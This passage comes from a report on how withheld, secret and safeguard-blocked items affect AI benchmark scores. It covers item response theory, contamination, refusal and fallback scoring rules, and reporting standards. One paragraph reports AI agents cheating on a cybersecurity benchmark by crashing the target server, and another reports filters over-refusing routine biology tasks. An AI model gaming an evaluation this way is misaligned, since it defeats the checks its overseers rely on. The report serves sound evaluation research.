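| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
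| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

The errors are similar, so the main advantage of ATLAS is that it uses fewer items. ATLAS can select from all the items, but an outsider estimating a full-suite score has only those that the makers released.

ATLAS also illustrates how discrimination affects predictions. Two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but one had solved more of the harder items. ATLAS estimated that model's ability at 1.2 and the other's at 0.6. The one-parameter model would have given both the same estimate.

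### Reference sets that are too small

Most suites with withheld items have results from far fewer models than ATLAS used. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines how having so few models affects the estimates. IRT software was designed for human tests, which usually have many more test-takers and far fewer items than AI benchmarks. The abilities of AI models may also cluster instead of following a bell curve.

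Jiang and colleagues simulated results under three common IRT models, using realistic item properties and abilities from six widely used benchmarks. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could produce unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

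These results do not show that CAISI's scores are wrong. CAISI uses the simplest IRT model, which has the fewest quantities to estimate. But 35 AI models provide limited information about each task. If each one attempts a task once, the standard error of the task's estimated difficulty is at least 0.34 logits, or about 59 points on CAISI's scale. Independent errors in difficulty largely cancel when an evaluator predicts an average over many withheld tasks, but shared errors do not, such as those that arise if the reference models are all weak in the subject that the withheld tasks cover.

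### Several abilities and differential item functioning

The one-parameter IRT model assumes that an AI model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. According to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), adding a discrimination parameter does not remove this assumption, although AI models can differ systematically in which items favour them.

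*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits IRT models to 192 language models' results on eight safety benchmarks and identifies three underlying abilities, which a single safety score would not distinguish.

Suppose the withheld items in the worked example test laboratory skills, and the model's ability in that field is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Its expected score would then be 13% on the withheld items, not the predicted 28%, and about 42% on the full suite instead of 48%. The released results would not show this error, however many items were released.

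One remedy is to give each model a separate ability for each domain, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) does. This works if every domain has some released items. If the makers withhold all the laboratory tasks, an outsider can only infer a new model's laboratory ability from its results on other tasks, using how the two are related among the reference models.

Differential item functioning causes the same bias. If both withheld items were one logit harder for one developer's models than for other models of equal ability, a model from that developer would again score 13% instead of 28%. The published difficulties would be wrong only for that developer's models.

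To detect this, an evaluator needs anchor items that work the same way for both groups. For translated benchmarks, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) aligns the scales using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least across languages, then checks whether individual items are harder or easier than in English. The holder of a secret suite could do the same with two groups of models instead of two languages. Only the holder can run this check on withheld items, and only for groups among the models it has tested. The check cannot rule out that a new developer's models will behave differently.

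### Contaminated released items

Contamination of the released items is a form of differential item functioning, because it makes those items easier for the models exposed to them. In the worked example, suppose exposure raises the model's released-set score from 61% to 75%. Its estimated ability rises from 0.5 to about 1.26, and its predicted score on the withheld items rises from 28% to 44%, even though it is no better at the withheld items. The model would score 48% on the full suite without the exposure and 56% with it, but the estimate is 63%.

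The direction of the error depends on whether the reference models were exposed to the released items. If they all were, the fit will underestimate the difficulty of those items. A new model that was not exposed to them will then look weaker than it is, and its predicted score on the withheld items will be too low. More commonly, evaluators test the reference models when a benchmark is new, and later models train on the released items. The predicted scores for those later models then become increasingly inflated.

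Comparing old and new models is a poor way to measure how contamination affects scores. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) grouped models by whether their training data could have contained a benchmark. In one dataset, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no models old enough to rule out contamination. In another, the few uncontaminated models were also much weaker, and on one benchmark the estimated effect changed sign depending on the averaging method.

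They got clearer results by comparing each model's scores on original and paraphrased versions of the same questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. To calibrate this test, they used data from 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked test questions. Training on the original test set gave an average advantage of 18.7 points on the original wording, while training only on legitimate practice questions gave none. They needed a baseline from models that hadn't trained on the test questions, because paraphrasing lowered even those models' scores on one benchmark by about 21 points.

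Xiao and Cheng then fitted the one-parameter model separately to 47 public models' results on the original and paraphrased questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. In a simulation, contamination had to favour some models by about 16 points before the ranking changed much. Only one public model showed an advantage that large on any of the four benchmarks.

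This is reassuring about rankings on released items, at least for the models in the study, which are from about 2024 or earlier, but less so about scores on withheld items. If contamination raises every released score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the predicted scores can still be wrong. The paraphrase test also did not detect contamination in models that had trained on the paraphrased versions, although newly written questions of the same kind did.

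Faulty answer keys provide another check, because a model that often gives the official answer when that answer is wrong may have learned the key. Land and Bikel found a reward model (which scores other models' answers) that agreed with the key on 78% of the mislabelled items they detected, compared with 38% for its peers. They say contamination or excessive tuning for the benchmark could explain this.

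### Testing predictions on items held back from the fit

The holder of a suite can measure these errors by predicting results that it already has. For each reference model in turn, it would:

1. Estimate the difficulties of all the items without that model's results.
2. Estimate the model's ability from its results on the released items alone.
3. Predict its score on the withheld items and compare this with the actual score.

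If the predictions are too high for most models, something shifts them all upward. If they are right on average but too high for one developer's models, the withheld items probably function differently for those models. The holder can also check whether the stated intervals are wide enough, since about 95% of the actual scores should fall inside the 95% intervals. The holder should also compare the predictions with those from a simpler method, such as regression, to see whether IRT's extra assumptions improve accuracy.

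A weaker test is to hold back a random selection of individual results and predict them from the rest. Land and Bikel report that their model predicted unseen responses well in this kind of test, except on subsets with many mislabelled items. But results held back at random resemble those used to fit the model, so predicting them well is little evidence that the model can predict results on withheld items that differ from the released ones. If the benchmark's makers withheld a whole topic, a better test is to hold back another whole topic from the released items and predict the results on it.

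Prediction error also depends on which models are used to calibrate the items. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-2. When they calibrated the items without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, the average error in those models' predicted accuracy was about 4.5 points, compared with 3.3 for a random selection of models. The error was also about 4.5 points when they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and predicted later ones. In both tests ATLAS could still choose items from the whole benchmark, so the results do not cover withholding all the items in a topic.

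On GIM, the reasoning benchmark described earlier, ability estimates from the public and private problems typically differed by 0.13 logits. This is a rough guide to the error when released and withheld items are closely matched. In the worked example, an error of that size would change the predicted score on the withheld items by 2.5 points. Hazardous items are likely to differ more from the released ones, and only those who hold them can find out how much.

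DeepSeek's imputed cyber score is easier to check. The model's weights are open and CTF-Archive is public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model on all 285 challenges under CAISI's settings and compare the result with the estimated 32%.

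## When a model's safeguards block some items

A suite can have blocked items as well as secret and unrun ones. The evaluator submits a blocked item, but the model's safeguards against misuse stop it. Another model may answer all of these items, so two models' scores on the same suite can be based on different items.

Items can drop out in three ways:

- *Model refusal*: the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, and it declines this one.
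- *Classifier block*: a separate program run by the provider screens requests and answers, and stops one that it flags. The model may never see the item.
- *Fallback*: after a block, the service sends the request to a different model, usually a weaker one, and returns that model's answer.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists the areas its classifiers cover, which include cybersecurity, biology and the development of competing AI models. The guide says harmless work in these areas can also trigger them. A block can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. Once a conversation has switched to the fallback model, later requests in it go straight to that model for about an hour. If a block occurs at step five of a 50-step agent task, the fallback model could therefore do most of the work.

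Evaluators can easily miss blocked items. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* documents how its testing software, Inspect, handles them. By default, a blocked task usually scores zero and looks the same as a task the model tried and failed. Evaluators can instead set Inspect to report an error at each refusal. Inspect also records which model produced each answer.

### Four ways to score a blocked task

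Suppose model A takes 100 tasks. Its safeguards block 20, and it solves 64 of the other 80. Suppose a fallback model would solve 8 of the blocked tasks, and model A would solve 10 of them with its safeguards off.

| Treatment of the 20 blocked tasks | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64/100 | 64% | How many of these tasks can a user get done with model A as deployed? |
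| Drop them | 64/80 | 80% | How often does model A succeed on tasks its safeguards let through? |
| Count the fallback's answers | 72/100 | 72% | How many can a user get done with the fallback switched on? |
| Rerun them with safeguards off | 74/100 | 74% | How many can the underlying model solve? |

The 64% measures deployed usefulness. The 80%, which evaluators often treat as a measure of underlying capability, measures it only if model A would solve the blocked tasks at the same rate as the others, which means 16 of the 20. Without a rerun, model A's capability on the full suite could be anywhere from 64% to 84%.

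Dropping tasks for one model can also reverse a comparison. Suppose model B has no blocks and solves 68 of the 80 tasks that model A could attempt and 7 of the 20 that model A could not, for a total of 75 out of 100. Model A appears to lead by 80% to 75%, but only because model B's score includes 20 hard tasks that model A's leaves out. On the 80 tasks that both attempted, model B leads by 85% to 80%.

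How to score blocked tasks depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a model for security work should count them as failures, or count the fallback's answers if it would use the fallback. A regulator who wants to know what someone could do after getting around the safeguards needs the 74%, because the 64% would understate it.

### Reading scores with coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a suite's items on which a model produced a scorable attempt. Model A's coverage is 80% and model B's is 100%.

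*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) provides an extreme example. In its benchmark, agents rank laboratory experiments by outcome. It has 100 public tasks based on published studies and 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. All 125 refusals came from Anthropic's classifier for biological risk. The two models refused every medicine task and most of the biology and chemistry tasks, but few of the materials science tasks.

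The benchmark's grader gives −1 to any run without a valid ranking, the same score it gives a ranking in exactly the wrong order. Under this rule, the two Claude models have the lowest scores of 13 configurations (combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software), at −0.33 and −0.54. When Tu and colleagues leave out refusals and other runs without a usable ranking, and also include the private tasks, the same two models have the highest scores, at 0.49 and 0.44.

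The −1 penalty is harsh, since a model that guessed would do better on average than one that refused. But even if each missing public result counted as 0, Opus 5.5 would score only about 0.22, roughly level with the weakest of the other 11 configurations, and Fable 5.1 would score about 0.14.

Tu and colleagues report the number of scored tasks beside each mean. They also adjust the means to account for which tasks each model completed. They estimate how hard each task was and how much better or worse each configuration did than the others on the same tasks, then project each configuration's average over all 100 public tasks. The adjustment lowers Opus 5.5's mean only from 0.491 to 0.478, but moves Fable 5.1 from second place to fourth.

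This projection assumes that a configuration's advantage is about the same on every kind of task. Some evidence supports this. The refused tasks were neither detectably harder nor easier for the other configurations, and discipline explained little of why particular configurations did well on particular tasks. But neither Claude model has any scored medicine tasks, so nobody has checked the assumption in medicine for the two models whose projections rely on it most.

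Comparing all the configurations on shared tasks avoids the assumption but discards most of the benchmark. Eleven of the 13 configurations share 94 of the 116 public and private tasks. Adding the two Claude models cuts the common set to 28 tasks, 20 of them in materials science. The same six configurations lead on this set as on the adjusted public scores, which supports the broad ranking but provides little evidence about biology or medicine.

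Low coverage also makes scores imprecise. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.42 on the private tasks, but it completed only three of the 16, so the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.93. The private tasks are meant to rule out contamination, and with an interval this wide they can barely do that for this model.

### When refusals count as failures

*CyberBench* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, tests whether agents can trigger and repair security flaws in open-source software. Vals AI counts refusals as failures and marks affected results on the leaderboard. A ban icon means that the model refused some tasks. A split icon means that a fallback model helped, and readers can then switch to a counterfactual score that counts every fallback-affected task as a failure.

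On the leaderboard of 5 November 2026, the ordinary version of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% and ranked 40th of 48, while a version labelled "CVP" scored 74.6% and ranked ninth. The label probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives enrolled companies and researchers a version of the earlier Opus 5 with looser restrictions, according to SecurityWeek. If so, the 19-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lowered Opus 5.5's score on this benchmark. The estimate may be too low, because the looser version could still have blocked some tasks.

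GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 41.1% on CyberBench, while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3%. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Astra's low score, since it was among the four strongest agents on *CWE-bench*, which also tests finding and repairing security flaws. Astra's CyberBench runs averaged about four minutes, compared with 16 for Luna, which is consistent with many of them ending in refusals. Someone using this leaderboard to identify models that would be dangerous if misused could easily misjudge Astra.

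### Scores that include a fallback's answers

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 before its June release, it let flagged requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and counted the resulting answers. This happened on about 8% of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9, but that score reflects answers from both models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of the questions falling back to Opus 4.8. Counting all of those as failures could lower the score to as little as 44%, slightly below Opus 4.8's score of just under 46%. If Opus 4.8 got the diverted questions right at its usual rate, the loss would be about 4 points and Fable 5 would stay ahead. Fable 5 therefore probably does rank first on this test, but the blended score isn't enough to be certain.

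An average over many benchmarks can hide a large effect on one of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, compares two sets of scores that Vals AI published for Fable 5. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall index score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it lowered the model's score from 93.2% to 55.6% and its rank from second to 94th.

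Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a third score, with the fallback tasks dropped:

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks with fallback | 195 | 23 |
| Score with the fallback's answers | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score with fallback tasks as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score with fallback tasks dropped | 41.8% | 86.5% |

The choice of rule changes the score by less than 8 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, but by a factor of four on SRE Bench. Fable 5.1 completed only 67 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks without help, so its unaided score on the full set could be anywhere from 11% to 85%. None of the three rules gives a good estimate of its capability there.

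Another option is to compare models only on tasks that did not trigger the fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, *Agents' Last Exam* did this for Fable 5, which passed 22.8% of those tasks, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's blended score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. The results on tasks without the fallback suggest that Fable 5 is well ahead of Opus 4.8 and close to GPT-5.5, at least on tasks its classifiers allow.

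Sources also report fallback rates in different units. Anthropic put Fable 5's rate at under 5% of sessions, while the 8% from Artificial Analysis is a share of tasks. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models supplied about 4% of output tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. This doesn't show that blocks became half as common, because a short answer to a blocked science question adds far fewer tokens than a long coding task. Flagged requests could now go to the stronger Opus 5, which could raise the blended score even if Fable 5.1 were no better than Fable 5.

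### Running with safeguards off

CAISI avoids much of this problem in its capability tests. For its report on GLM-5.2, it tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had disabled system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. The ability scores described in the previous section use results from these runs. CAISI tested safeguards separately, using the publicly available configurations of the US models it included. In one of these tests, it counted how many messages each model completed on exploit-development tasks before the model began refusing or blocking.

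Reporting capability and safeguards separately is better than combining them in one score, particularly when comparing US and Chinese models. CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, where no provider's classifier screened the requests. If it had left the classifiers on for the US models, only the US models' capability scores would have been lower.

However, CAISI tested the models only with their own refusal training in place. A model may therefore have declined some tasks it could have solved, so even these scores may understate what it could do for someone who removed that training. Most evaluators also can't repeat the runs on the closed models, because the public versions have the safeguards on.

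### Which items safeguards block

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that safeguards blocked items neither at random nor strictly by hazard. If the blocking were random, dropping the blocked items would make the score less precise but would not bias it. If it strictly followed hazard, an analyst could use published hazard ratings to work out which items were likely to be missing.

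Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 "red-team" tasks that contain a hidden hazard. One routine task is a request for peptides that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research. One red-team task is a request for help producing a protein described only in an attached file, and the protein turns out to be toxic. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software on every task three times.

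Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks. Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for instance, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond more to wording such as "pathogen" than to the underlying biology.

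The design exaggerates the contrast, because the red-team tasks were deliberately written without obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contain them. In an ordinary suite of hazardous tasks, where the wording makes the danger obvious, blocking would probably match hazard more closely. But the results show that an analyst can't predict which items a filter will block from a hazard rating alone.

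A task's topic is a better but still incomplete guide to whether the model will refuse it. LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff worked on the same benchmark, ran Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology tests. The model almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology and never refused those on model organisms such as zebrafish. It answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one therapeutics benchmark. LatchBio says it is hard to compare the capabilities of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 because such samples are small and the attempted problems differ in difficulty.

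Refusals also depend on the agent software that runs the model. On LatchBio's SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49% of the time in software called Pi and 17% in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a list of blocked items from one setup holds for another.

LatchBio found that most refusals outside its biosecurity tests came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. Late blocks like these could introduce another bias. If a classifier reacts to what an agent produces, an agent close to a working exploit may be more likely to trigger it than one that has made no progress. Likely successes would then be overrepresented among the missing results. These results would be "missing not at random", so weighting by topic would not correct the score.

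Providers can also change their safeguards without changing a model's name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with added safeguards. Mercor, which runs the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, found that the model's score on diagnosing faults from system data fell from 69.7% to 50.3% after the re-release. Its score on integration tasks fell by only 2 points, and its score on a separate benchmark of agent work hardly changed. A comparison that used the original release's June score for one kind of task and the new release's score for another would mix two different products.

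## What a report must disclose about withheld items

The methods in the earlier sections depend on facts that only the evaluator or the suite's makers have. A reader can't work out worst-case bounds, for example, without knowing how many items are missing. Seven disclosures cover most of what a reader needs:

| Disclosure | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of items in the suite, released, run and scored | Calculate the withheld share, the coverage and the largest possible error |
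| Rule for withholding items, and when the makers fixed it | Judge whether the released items resemble a random sample |
| Who had access to which items | Identify the scores that contamination could have raised |
| Topic and difficulty mix of released and withheld items | Weight the results |
| Separate scores on released and withheld items | Measure the gap between them |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Tell differences between models from noise |
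| Imputed results, with their method and error | Keep estimates apart from measurements |

These come on top of what any benchmark report needs, such as the model version, the scaffold and the safeguards that were active.

### Counting the items

Item counts are less straightforward than they sound. In the cybersecurity audit mentioned at the start, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, only three of the eight documented sizes matched the released ones:

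| Benchmark | Reported | Released | Released minus reported | Scored in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecBench | 47,910 | 3,000 | −44,910 | 661 |
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0 | 8,100 |
| SECURE | 4,068 | 4,068 | 0 | 2,502 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,240 | 30,290 | +50 | 30,000 |
| SecEval | 2,126 | 2,189 | +63 | 2,189 |
| CyberMetric | 10,000 | 10,180 | +180 | 500 |
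| CTI-Bench | 4,947 | 5,610 | +663 | 4,610 |

SecBench is the only one of these benchmarks with fewer questions in its release than in its documentation. It documents 47,910 questions but its release contains 3,000, so w is about 94% for the public. The auditors kept only the English questions, which left 661. A "SecBench score" could therefore refer to any of these three sets of questions.

In the other four mismatches, the release is larger than the reported total. For CTI-Bench, the auditors added up the reported total from figures in its paper. That total counts 397 attack techniques instead of the 60 questions about them, and it leaves out an extra set of 1,000 questions that is in the release. Subtracting the released size from the reported one therefore gives −663, which cannot be the number of questions withheld.

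A report should also state how many answers were scored. One CTI-Bench task leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator. The model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to the task's 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It therefore scored 100% under that rule, though it answered only 0.2% of all the questions correctly.

A score corrected for refusals is hard to interpret without the uncorrected score and the number of answers it is based on. For example, SecureBio compared a pre-release model with the "refusal-corrected" performance of other models, two of which had refused between 35% and 90% of the datasets in question.

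### When the makers chose the items, and who had them

Suppose an evaluator runs model A on all 200 tasks in a suite, and it solves 110, or 55%. The evaluator then withholds 40 of the 90 tasks it failed. Model A's score on the 160 released tasks is 110 out of 160, or 69%. Anyone who checks the released results will find them correct.

Even evaluators who don't intend to mislead have more reason to look for faults in tasks that strong models fail, and removing only the faulty tasks they find that way raises the scores. A report should therefore give both the rule for withholding items and the date the makers fixed the list of withheld items. The rule alone isn't enough if it involves judgement. If the rule is "We withheld the hazardous tasks", the makers could still decide which tasks are hazardous after seeing the results. A published commitment, explained in the next section, can show that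 the list existed on a given date.

The report should also give the dates when each person or organization had access to the withheld items, including the contractors who wrote them. A developer that received the items in June can't have used them to train a model it finished in March, but it could have used them for the next one. Testing a model through a developer's own servers requires sending the developer the text of the withheld items, so the report should list any such tests and whether the developer could keep the text.

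### Describing both parts of the suite

If a report gives the released-set score, the full-suite score and w, the fraction of items withheld, a reader can calculate the score on the withheld items. When 20% of the items are withheld, that score is five times the full-suite score minus four times the released-set score. For example, if the full-suite score is 55% and the released-set score is 60%, the score on the withheld items is 35%.

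The calculation also magnifies rounding errors. If both percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the score on the withheld items could be from 30.5% to 39.5%. Reporting the counts, 96 of 160 and 110 of 200, avoids this because subtracting them gives exactly 14 of 40. Reporting separate counts for the two parts is better still.

A report should give the topic and difficulty mix in the same unit as the score. In *CyberDualEval*, the validated subset had too many low-risk items when counted by task and too few when counted by exploit phase. The report should also explain where its difficulty labels came from, since question writers' labels can be a poor guide to how hard items are for models.

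A report also needs to label its uncertainty interval. "±3 points" alone could mean the error for the full suite, the larger error for similar tasks in general, or the variation between repeated runs.

Readers of an imputed result need to know how many items the model attempted, how the evaluator chose them, what data and method produced the prediction, and how large the prediction's error is. CAISI named the method behind DeepSeek's imputed cyber score but gave neither the number of tasks attempted nor the error.

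### What STREAM requires

The most detailed reporting standard for hazardous suites comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark evaluations of chemical and biological risks. A model report can satisfy each criterion fully, partially or not at all. Several of the criteria bear on withheld items:

| Disclosure | What STREAM requires |
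|---|---|
| Item counts | Number of items run; for full credit, also the number in the original test |
| Withholding rule | For full credit, how the evaluator chose a subset, but not when |
| Access | The developer's role, if it helped to create the test |
| Topic and difficulty mix | Nothing beyond whether an example item is representative |
| Separate scores | Nothing specific |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure; for full credit, also the number of runs |
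| Imputed results | Nothing specific, though full credit requires flagging scoring details that readers would not expect |

STREAM also requires at least one example item with a sample answer. Developers may redact major parts of the example, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, the report must state whether the example is representative of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat, and explain any limitation. In the sample report text that McCaslin and colleagues provide, the redacted example is at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Giving the percentile is much more useful than giving an example alone, which could be the easiest item in the test.

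Under other criteria, a report must state which safeguards were active and, where refusals affected the results, should give their extent, for instance as the number of items refused. The standard also includes a criterion on whether the developer decided in advance which scores would indicate a dangerous capability. It has no similar criterion for deciding in advance which items to use, though the same reason applies.

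All of this information has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's size appears only in the paper that introduced it, the developer gets no credit. This rule is sensible because the developer may have run an older or shorter version.

STREAM measures how well developers report an evaluation, so a weak evaluation can still get full marks. A developer could also satisfy it while omitting much of what a reader needs to know about withheld items. For example, "We ran 160 of 200 tasks, leaving out the hazardous ones" tells readers how many tasks were withheld and by what rule, but doesn't let them estimate the effect on the score.

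### How three model reports did

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to three reports that predate it, all from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the researchers behind STREAM graded the reports and sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

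Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partially, and seven were not met by any report. Reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, even partially, and the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23.

None of the reports included an example question. This was a particular problem for the Opus 4 report's private 33-question test on knowledge of biological weapons and the steps to make them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, or how detailed an answer had to be. The researchers argue that publishing one example, redacted if necessary, would tell readers a lot about such a test with little risk of contamination.

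The reports also show why an item count doesn't fully identify a test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The o3 and Gemini reports also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

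These results are well over a year old, and the researchers had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. The results are therefore better evidence of which disclosures developers find difficult than of what they currently disclose.

### Transcripts, the NIST draft and the EU code

A count of solved tasks is only as accurate as the grading. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, describe a search of CAISI's past test transcripts, which record each step an agent took. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the transcripts. They crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two other benchmarks, the rates were well under 1%.

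CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, which came out of this work, encourages evaluators to share transcripts. Public transcripts for SWE-bench let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole after someone discovered it. An evaluator that wants to preserve a held-out set can share data on a representative subset of tasks. If an evaluator can't share any transcripts, CAISI suggests that it publish the test configuration and the method it used to review the transcripts.

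A subset drawn only from the released tasks isn't representative of the withheld ones, which may have loopholes of their own. If the makers withheld tasks to prevent contamination, they could retire a few at random and publish the transcripts from those tasks. If the tasks are hazardous, someone outside the organisation has to read the transcripts in private.

CAISI is also preparing more general, voluntary guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The draft divides its practices into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a public comment on the draft, describes the draft's first two practices as setting a clear objective and choosing benchmarks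 that meet it. When items are withheld, a stated objective helps because it determines whether the score is supposed to describe the full suite or similar tasks in general.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, already refers readers to the draft NIST AI 800-2 for methodological questions about testing agents.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves developers more discretion over what they publish. Signatories give their model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material from a summary to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid undermining their safety and security measures. Those grounds could cover the text of a hazardous task, but would rarely justify hiding how many tasks the developer left out. However, the summary only has to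 describe the results at a high level, so a developer could probably comply without mentioning withheld items.

### Weighing disclosure against hazard

The number of withheld items, the date of the list and the names of those with access reveal very little about any single task, so hazard is a poor reason to omit them. Topic labels, difficulty tables, examples and transcripts need more care to publish.

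Details published about withheld items could together help someone plan an attack, even if they include no questions or answers. A specific topic label can reveal that experts consider a particular technique dangerous, and a low difficulty beside it shows that AI models can already help with that technique. A table of which model solved which task, which is very useful for item response theory, would also show which model to ask. If the makers withheld items only to prevent contamination, the main risk is that developers will use the labels to write practice tasks, so the makers can publish more.

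Broad categories reduce the risk. The makers can label an item "biology" instead of naming the technique, and "hard" instead of giving its exact difficulty. They should also merge very small groups. If a suite has 12 tasks on toxins and 11 are public, publishing a model's score on all 12 reveals whether it solved the withheld one.

A report can instead publish separate totals for topic and difficulty, but this makes weighting less accurate. Suppose that 28 of 40 withheld tasks are in biology and 12 in computer security, and that 30 of the 40 are hard. The number of hard biology tasks could be anything from 18 to 28, and an analyst whose model is weak at those tasks would want the exact number.

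McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give details too sensitive for any public table to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. The statement should be specific, such as "The institute confirms that the model solved 14 of the 40 withheld tasks." Readers couldn't tell what the institute checked or found from a statement like "the institute reviewed our evaluation."

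The makers may limit detail for reasons other than physical danger. The cybersecurity auditors' software exports overall scores and test settings but withholds question-level content, partly because detailed accounts of a benchmark's weaknesses could help people game it.

### A specimen disclosure

The following invented disclosure is for model A on a suite of 200 tasks, 40 of them withheld as hazardous:

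> The suite has 200 tasks, of which 160 are public. The evaluator ran all 200 and imputed no results. Two reviewers rated every task against published hazard criteria, and the evaluator withheld each task that either reviewer rated as high-risk. It fixed the list on 2 March 2026, before running any model, and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files that day. The evaluator and a government AI institute hold the withheld tasks. Model A's developer did not receive them before the test, but its servers processed them during the test under a contract that forbids the developer to keep them. The developer's safety classifier was active and blocked four withheld tasks, which count as failures. The score comes from the first of two full runs, as planned in advance. Model A solved 112 tasks in the second run. The 95% interval for performance on similar tasks, in the same proportions,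 is 48% to 62%. A task counts as easy if at least six of 12 reference models solved it. The appendix contains a redacted withheld task that four reference models solved; the median for withheld tasks is three. It also contains transcripts for 20 public tasks chosen at random. The government institute read the transcripts for all 40 withheld tasks and confirms the counts below.

| | Released | Withheld | Full suite |
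|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks | 70 | 28 | 98 |
| Computer security tasks | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| Easy tasks solved | 75 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 81 of 110 |
| Hard tasks solved | 21 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 29 of 90 |
| Tasks blocked | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All tasks solved | 96 of 160 (60%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

These numbers let a reader investigate why the full-suite score is five points below the released-set score. Weighting by difficulty, as before, predicts 18 solved withheld tasks and a full-suite score of 57%, so the larger share of hard tasks explains three of the five points. Model A solved only 14 withheld tasks, and the four blocked tasks could account for that whole shortfall.

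If the evaluator had not run the withheld tasks, the disclosure would need a different headline:

> Model A solved 96 of the 160 tasks it attempted (60%). The evaluator did not run the other 40, so the full-suite score could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. Weighting by difficulty gives an estimate of 57%, which assumes that model A would solve withheld tasks at the same rate as released tasks of similar difficulty. Nobody has tested this assumption for model A.

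## How outsiders can verify a score on items they cannot see

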